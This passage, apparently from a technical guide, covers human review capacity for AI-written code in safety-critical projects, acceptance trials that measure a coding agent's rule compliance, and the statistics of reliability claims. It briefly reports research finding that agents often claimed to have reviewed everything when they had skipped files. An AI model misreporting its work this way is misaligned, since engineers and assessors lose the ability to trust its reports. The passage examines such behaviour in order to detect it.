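The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that reversals miss many defects and maintenance problems. This limitation is especially important for safety functions. A fault in a customer-support program may produce complaints within hours, but a fault in a pump's detector alarm may go unnoticed until a detector fails.

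Public projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open AI repositories from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so agents are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

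Each AI-written change may also need more of a reviewer's time. At He and colleagues' company, such changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. LeadDev reports on a study of 3.52 million changes at another large technology company, where AI-generated C++ changes received 1.39 times as many comments and 1.92 times as many review threads that blocked the merge.

### How well people find defects in AI-written code

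Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, 61.1% of whom reported requiring more evidence for these changes. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These are stated intentions, and the rise in silent approvals at He and colleagues' company suggests that reviewers under pressure may act differently.

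*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) used eye tracking to study how 32 practitioners reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough inspection. The experiment did not measure how many defects participants found.

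*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but labelling a revision as written by AI or by a human had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. A smaller laboratory study with 28 participants, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), did find that people validated and repaired code better when they knew a model had written it.

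A team should therefore not expect an "AI-generated" label to make reviewers careful enough. Keeping functions simple is probably more effective. Orlanski and colleagues found that agents' code tends to become more complex as a project grows, and these results suggest that reviewers will then accept more of its errors.

AI comments can help a reviewer, but they also steer the reviewer's attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers were given reviews written by a model. They found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. To limit this effect, the pump reviewer could read the change and note any problems before opening the agent's comments.

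Models outperform people in some tests. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), they caught many more planted bugs than paid contractors did. The researchers say the contractors did not represent the best human performance, and attribute most of the difference to short reviews and gaps in the contractors' knowledge.

People and agents also notice different things, which is a good reason to use both. According to *PROBE* (2026), agents tend to report local faults such as wrong arithmetic, whereas the bugs that maintainers fix more often involve incomplete handling of inputs or errors in a program's public interface. On the pump, an agent might be more likely to spot the 16-bit multiplication, and an engineer the unhandled detector fault.

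### How much code a team can review

A team can estimate how many lines of code it can review by multiplying the number of reviewers, the hours each can spend, and the lines each can inspect per hour. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which draws on older research into code inspection, gives a usual rate of 100 to 200 lines an hour and a limit of about two hours per session.

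Slower inspection appears to find more defects. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that, at one organisation, people who inspected a colleague's code at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68% of the defects present, while developers who reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14%. Speed can't explain the whole difference, because the second group was also checking its own work.

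Suppose the pump project has four reviewers who can each manage four two-hour sessions a week, or 32 hours in total. At 150 lines an hour, they can review 4,800 lines a week if one person reads each line. The next table shows what happens if the agent submits more and the reviewers read faster to keep up. The detection rates come from a 1991 study by Russell that *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites.

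| Lines submitted per week | Lines each reviewer must read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 150 | 3.7 | 178 |
| 14,400 | 450 | 1.5 | 216 |
| 24,000 | 750 | 0.8 | 192 |

At 24,000 lines a week, the reviewers read five times as much code as at 4,800 but find only slightly more errors. If errors were equally common throughout the code, they would miss about 700 that they would have found at the slower speed. Review at 24,000 lines a week can reasonably be called nominal, since every change still gets an approval but most of the benefit is lost. Reviews start to become less effective at much lower volumes, and a safety project should treat 4,800 lines a week as its limit.

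The error counts are out of date. Russell measured human-written code more than 30 years ago, and a modern analyser would catch many errors before review. Inspectors may also have read faster when the code was simpler. The team should use the table for the general pattern and measure its own rates.

The practical limit is lower still, because reviewers must also read the tests. If the agent writes one line of test for each line of product code, the team can accept 2,400 lines of product code a week. If two people must read every line, the limit falls to 1,200.

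Agents can exceed these limits easily. The 16 agents that built the C compiler produced about 50,000 lines a week. Reviewing one week's output at 150 lines an hour would take 333 hours, which would require 42 reviewers on the pump team's schedule.

The simplest control is a limit on the review queue. When a week's worth of code is waiting, the harness stops giving the agent new coding tasks until reviewers catch up. Meanwhile, the agent can fix problems the analyser found or remove code that isn't needed to meet any requirement, before reviewers spend time on it.

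### Whether human review should give way to automatic checks

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that review by agents should replace mandatory human review of most changes. He claims that agents can meet all the usual goals of review at lower cost, and that people who review agents' code will end up approving it without real scrutiny. He proposes that separate agents review each change and call in a person only when they are uncertain or the risk is high.

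Unlike Monperrus, Zinovyeva and colleagues want qualified engineers to review everything their assistant produces for automotive software, where defective code can harm people. The two positions are closer on safety-critical code, because Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person is legally accountable.

Mandatory review probably can't keep up with unlimited output. The results from He and colleagues and the capacity calculation both support this. They don't show that automatic review is an adequate replacement, since the study at that company had no direct count of defects.

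Monperrus also cites research at Microsoft suggesting that everyday code review finds few deep bugs. Formal inspection has a much better record. According to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Fagan's 1976 study at IBM found 38 defects per thousand lines through inspection, compared with 8 through unit tests. His inspections were slow and highly structured, whereas much modern review is a quick reading before a merge. The weakness of quick reviews is therefore a reason for a safety project to inspect code carefully rather than abandon review.

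The evidence that agents can take over review is weaker than Monperrus suggests. Some of it comes from tests of how well agents fix bugs, which is a different task from finding every fault in a change that looks finished. An agent can also give different answers in different sessions, although Monperrus calls agents' reviews deterministic. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claimed to have reviewed everything when they had skipped files.

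Agents also struggle when the code contains no hint of the intended behaviour. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small experiment with one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. The code looked sensible, and in all five reviews Claude said the method was implemented correctly. A person without the specification might have missed the bug too, so any reviewer needs the specification. An engineer who knows the product may also notice when the specification itself is wrong.

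Bringing in a person only when an agent is uncertain requires the agent to report its uncertainty, which agents rarely do. Using several models as reviewers would help somewhat, but different models make many of the same mistakes.

In a safety project, it is best to automate every check that tools can do reliably, such as formatting, decidable coding rules and test results, so that engineers have more time for requirements, missing cases and deviations. If engineers still can't inspect all the code that needs human review, the project has to add reviewers, replace some reviews with proofs that the certification authority accepts, or have the agent produce less code.

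## Measuring an agent's reliability on your own project

A team can't tell from published compliance rates how well an agent will follow the team's own rules. In the tests described so far, the rates varied with the model, the harness, the task and the rule, and hardly any of the tests used safety-critical code. A team that wants a figure to show an assessor has to run an acceptance trial, in which the agent does realistic work and checkers record which rules it follows. The statistical methods for the trial come from research on ordinary software and on language models used as judges, but they apply equally to safety projects.

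### Setting up an acceptance trial

1. Fix the configuration. Record the exact model, the harness version, its settings and a hash of each context file (a short code that changes whenever the file does).
2. List every rule that the agent has to follow, and mark each as a product rule or a process rule.
3. Build a checker for each rule and try it on examples with known answers.
4. Choose tasks as long and as varied as the real ones.
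5. Plant known defects and conflicts in some of the tasks.
6. Write down the acceptance limits before the first run, including how to count runs that end in a question or run out of budget.
7. Run each task several times, always from the same version of the code.
8. Report per-rule and full compliance by position in the session.

McMillan's experiment is a good model for running the tests. His script reset the repository before every session and stored the model, the task and the file hashes with each result. He also kept separate installations of Claude Code at fixed versions, so that an automatic update couldn't change the harness during the experiment.

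For the pump project, part of the rule list might look like this:

| Rule | Kind | Checker | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function has one exit | Product | Static analyser | Changes that add or edit a function |
| Every requirement number appears in a test name | Product | Script | Changes that add a requirement number |
| Run the analyser before each commit | Process | The harness's log of commands | Every commit |
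| Stop if a task needs a new limit | Process | The harness's log and an engineer | Tasks that need a new limit |
| Report required tests that did not run | Process | Script that compares the report with the server's log | Tasks where a test is skipped |

Each checker needs three possible verdicts: followed, broken and not applicable. Without the third, a script that finds nothing to check will often report success, as 62% of Voria and colleagues' accepted scripts did. The last two rules in the table will rarely apply by chance, so the team has to write tasks that trigger them.

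The team should also run the checkers on the existing code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) checked many projects' code against the folder, file and dependency rules in their context files, and found that the code broke many of these rules from the day they were written. If the pump code already has 40 early returns, a checker that looks at whole files will count them as the agent's violations, so it should count only those that the agent's change adds.

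Short tasks can hide a decline in compliance. In two of McMillan's five tasks, the agent wrote about one new function per session, so those tasks could not show the drop that appeared when it wrote 15 or more. If real sessions on the pump last long enough for the harness to summarise the context, some of the trial sessions should too.

Planted defects show how the agent behaves in situations that ordinary tasks may not produce. The team could give the agent a test that contradicts AIR-1, unplug the detector simulator, or ask it to review a function that confuses microlitres with millilitres. An engineer knows the right response in each case, so the result is easy to judge.

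Measuring reliability takes repeated runs because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). Across 60,000 attempts at a common benchmark of software tasks, scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero did not remove the variation.

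A steady overall score can hide inconsistent results on individual test cases. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one configuration whose quality scores had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results. The researchers chose a mid-range model to expose such variation, so a stronger one may be more consistent.

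### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the agent follows the single-exit rule in all 300 trials, where a trial is one change to which the rule applies. If its true violation rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no violations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below about 1%. This is the 3/*n* rule that Tan cites. One violation would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to 2.1%.

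The bound applies only to that rule. To claim that the agent follows every rule in 99% of its changes, the team needs about 300 changes that break no rules.

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, but changes from the same session are not. An agent that misreads a rule at the start of a session may break it in every function it writes afterward. The intraclass correlation measures how similar the results within a session are. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike than results from different sessions, to 1, when every change in a session has the same result. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for repeated agent tests, but groups results by task rather than by session.

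A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per session and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 30 changes in each of ten sessions and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. The table's upper bounds on the violation rate after 300 trials without a violation use this correction. They are approximate, but they show how much the number of sessions matters.

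| Source of the 300 trials | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sessions of 3 changes | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 30 sessions of 10 changes | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 10 sessions of 30 changes | 1.0% | 3.8% | 14% | 26% |

If the agent never breaks a rule during the test, the team can't estimate how strongly results within a session are correlated, because all the results are the same. The team can use an estimate from a rule that the agent sometimes breaks, or assume the worst and count each session as a single observation. For a given number of sessions, covering more tasks is usually better than repeating the same ones, because the team would learn a lot about one task from three hundred sessions on it but very little about the rest of the project.

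### When the checker makes mistakes

A checker's mistakes can distort the measured compliance rate. Suppose the checker fails 8% of compliant work and passes 8% of violations, and the agent follows the rule in 95% of cases. The measured rate would be 0.92 × 95% + 0.08 × 5% = 87.8%. Even a perfect agent would score only 92%, so a team that measured 95% in a large trial would have to conclude that its estimate of the checker's errors was wrong.

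Other combinations distort the same 95% differently:

| Compliant work wrongly failed | Violations wrongly passed | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 87.8% |
| 8% | 0% | 87.4% |
| 0% | 8% | 95.4% |
| 0% | 50% | 97.5% |

The team therefore needs both error rates to correct a result. An overall agreement rate, such as the 92% that Wen and colleagues report for their scoring, is not enough.

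*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a correction that works for any checker with two verdicts. It subtracts the share of violations the checker wrongly passes from the measured rate, then divides by one minus the sum of the checker's two error rates. Here the result is (0.878 − 0.08) / 0.84 = 0.95, which is the true rate.

A team estimates the checker's error rates from examples that engineers have judged, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the checker makes eight errors on 100 compliant changes and eight on 100 violations. If 1,000 independent trials then give a measured rate of 87.8%, Lee and colleagues' method puts the true rate between about 89% and 100%. With a perfect checker, 1,000 trials at 95% would give a range of about 94% to 96%. More trials would barely narrow the wider range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the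 100 compliant examples. With a poor checker, the correction divides by a small number, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable.

An engineer can avoid much of this by rereading every violation that the checker reports and removing the false alarms. In the example there would be 122 to reread, which is manageable. The violations that the checker missed are harder to find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language model judging agents that handled transactions recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It concludes that a reported violation rate of zero from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate without independent human data. Planted violations can supply some of that data if they resemble the ones that agents really commit. If the checker catches half of the planted violations, 300 independent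 trials with no reported violations put an upper bound of about 2% on the violation rate, instead of 1%.

Clustered trials and checker errors usually occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, accounts for both in one calculation. A program draws papers at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original sample. It also redraws the checker's error rates to reflect their uncertainty, then calculates the corrected result. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the uncertainty range. A team could do the same with sessions in place of papers, as long as its trial has produced at least a few violations. If there were none, every redrawn sample would also contain none, and the range would be far too narrow.

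### Rules that an average conceals

Suppose the project has 20 rules and the agent follows them 95% of the time on average. It might follow each rule 95% of the time, or it might always follow 19 rules and never follow the other one, as in the pattern that Voria and colleagues found. If failures are independent in the first case, about 36% of changes that involve all 20 rules would comply fully, compared with none in the second.

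The two cases also need different remedies. If the agent never follows one particular rule, the team can rewrite that rule or enforce it in the build. If it fails occasionally across all 20 rules, a person or a tool has to check every rule on every change.

The trial report should therefore have one row per rule, showing how many changes the rule applied to and how often the agent followed it in the early, middle and late parts of a session. An agent could average 95% across all rules and still never follow the one about reporting skipped tests, in which case an assessor shouldn't accept it on the basis of the average.

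### When a result expires

A trial result belongs to the configuration that produced it. No standard appears to say how much of a trial to repeat after a change, but the following would be reasonable:

| Change | What to re-run |
|---|---|
| New model version | The whole trial |
| New harness | The whole trial |
| Minor harness update or new setting | The longest tasks and the planted conflicts, then everything if the results differ |
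| Edited context file | Tasks for the changed rules and a sample of the others |
| Much larger code base | The longest tasks, starting from the current code |
| New kind of task | A trial on tasks of that kind |
| New checker or analyser version | No agent runs, only a new check of the stored changes |

A change of harness deserves as much attention as a change of model. GLM-5.2 fully complied about half as often when Wen and colleagues moved it to another harness. The model and harness also tend to change together, as they did in McMillan's test of Opus 4.7. If the new model works in the old harness, a team can test one change at a time.

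A measurement of reliability also has to distinguish real changes from ordinary variation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) therefore separates differences between configurations from run-to-run noise. This can take many sessions. According to McMillan's calculations, 50 sessions per condition gave at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point shift in compliance, but only a 70% to 99% chance of detecting a 10-point shift, depending on what he varied. Comparing five sessions before an update with five after it would reveal only very large changes.

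Even a small edit to a context file can cause problems, because a rule that nobody updated may now be wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices, unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. A high compliance score in such a case would mean that the agent was following outdated rules. When the pump team changes a rule, it also has to update the checker, or the trial will count obeying the old rule as a success.

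The provider of a hosted model may also change it without changing the version name. A team can check for this by repeating 20 short tasks every month. If compliance with a rule has dropped from nearly 100% to 85%, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 20 tasks will show a violation.

The checkers are worth keeping in the build after the trial. The same source reports 88.3% compliance with ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks that run outside the model, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt.

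### Three billion hours

A trial of this kind measures how reliably the agent follows rules, but not how often the finished pump or aircraft will fail. A violation may be as minor as a misplaced comment or as serious as a disabled air alarm, and code that follows every rule can still implement a wrong requirement.

The limit on catastrophic failures in aircraft, about one in a billion hours, is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

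Testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate below one per billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence requires three billion hours without a failure. That is more than 340,000 years for one unit, or more than 340 years for 1,000 units running at once.

Butler and Finelli (1993) made the case in detail in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before its first failure, so even a test of 10,000 copies at once would take an expected 114 years to produce one. They also considered reliability growth models, which predict future failures from those recorded as engineers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs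 to reach the target, and that finding the last would take hundreds of thousands of years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief with evidence. Someone with no prior belief who has seen a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing. A thousand hours of failure-free testing therefore supports a claim of about a thousand hours of failure-free operation. To claim a million hours after such a test, an engineer must essentially have believed that figure beforehand.

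Testing can demonstrate lower reliability targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline that doesn't allow claims of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety software. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. The pump team could simulate 30,000 bubbles, if the simulated bubbles resembled real ones and the program checking the results was correct.

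### Why standards rely on process

If nobody can measure the failure rate before the product enters service, an authority has to accept other evidence. DO-178B, the edition before the current one, stated that it set no numerical targets for software errors because the available methods gave too little confidence. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the position as "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". By contrast, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at SIL 4, its highest level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

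The other evidence is mostly about process. The argument is that a new product deserves trust because the same process has produced good ones before, which is statistical reasoning even when nobody writes down a number. Littlewood and Strigini show that this argument gives little assurance on its own. If a process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, so the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short.

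Using an agent weakens this argument in two ways. First, past successes count only if the new project is similar to the old ones, and there is no agreed measure of similarity for software development. Second, if an assessor decides that work by agents is a new process, *n* goes back to zero and the formula gives one half.

Doubt about whether the agent followed the process also lowers confidence in the software. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in software when the team followed the full process, and 50% confident when it skipped steps. A one-in-five chance that the agent skipped steps without leaving a trace lowers the assessor's confidence from 90% to 82%. Better records can restore most of that confidence, but more product testing can do so only when the reliability target is modest.

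Advocates of agents can fairly reply that nobody has properly measured how process affects failure rate for human teams either. Littlewood and Strigini largely agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their own work after 20 years. They found little hard evidence that the recommended practices work, and no agreement among users of IEC 61508 on what a developer may claim after following the practices for a given grade. They also argue that good practice is evidence about the chance that software has no faults, rather than about a particular failure rate.

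The reply works against anyone who demands that agents give proof people never had to give, but it doesn't show that processes run by agents are as safe as those run by people. Products from processes run by people have been in service for decades. That record can't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, but processes run by agents don't yet have a comparable service record.

### Comparing the agent with people

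An assessor who hears that an agent follows 95% of the rules will want to know what percentage people follow. Published figures for human compliance with a whole set of project rules are hard to find. The broken rules in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* hint that existing code often breaks its owners' written rules, although agents may have produced some of that code. The comparison with AUMOVIO's engineers doesn't help much, because its checkers favoured the models' style.

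A team can produce its own baseline with little effort, because the checkers for product rules will run on any code. The pump team could run them on the last few hundred changes that engineers made while the same rules were in force. It should compare human and agent changes at the same stage, since human changes in the repository have usually passed a review and the agent's first drafts have not. For process rules, it can compare review approvals, test logs and trace links from before and after the team started using the agent. If the old records are too incomplete for this comparison, the team has no evidence that its engineers followed those rules either.
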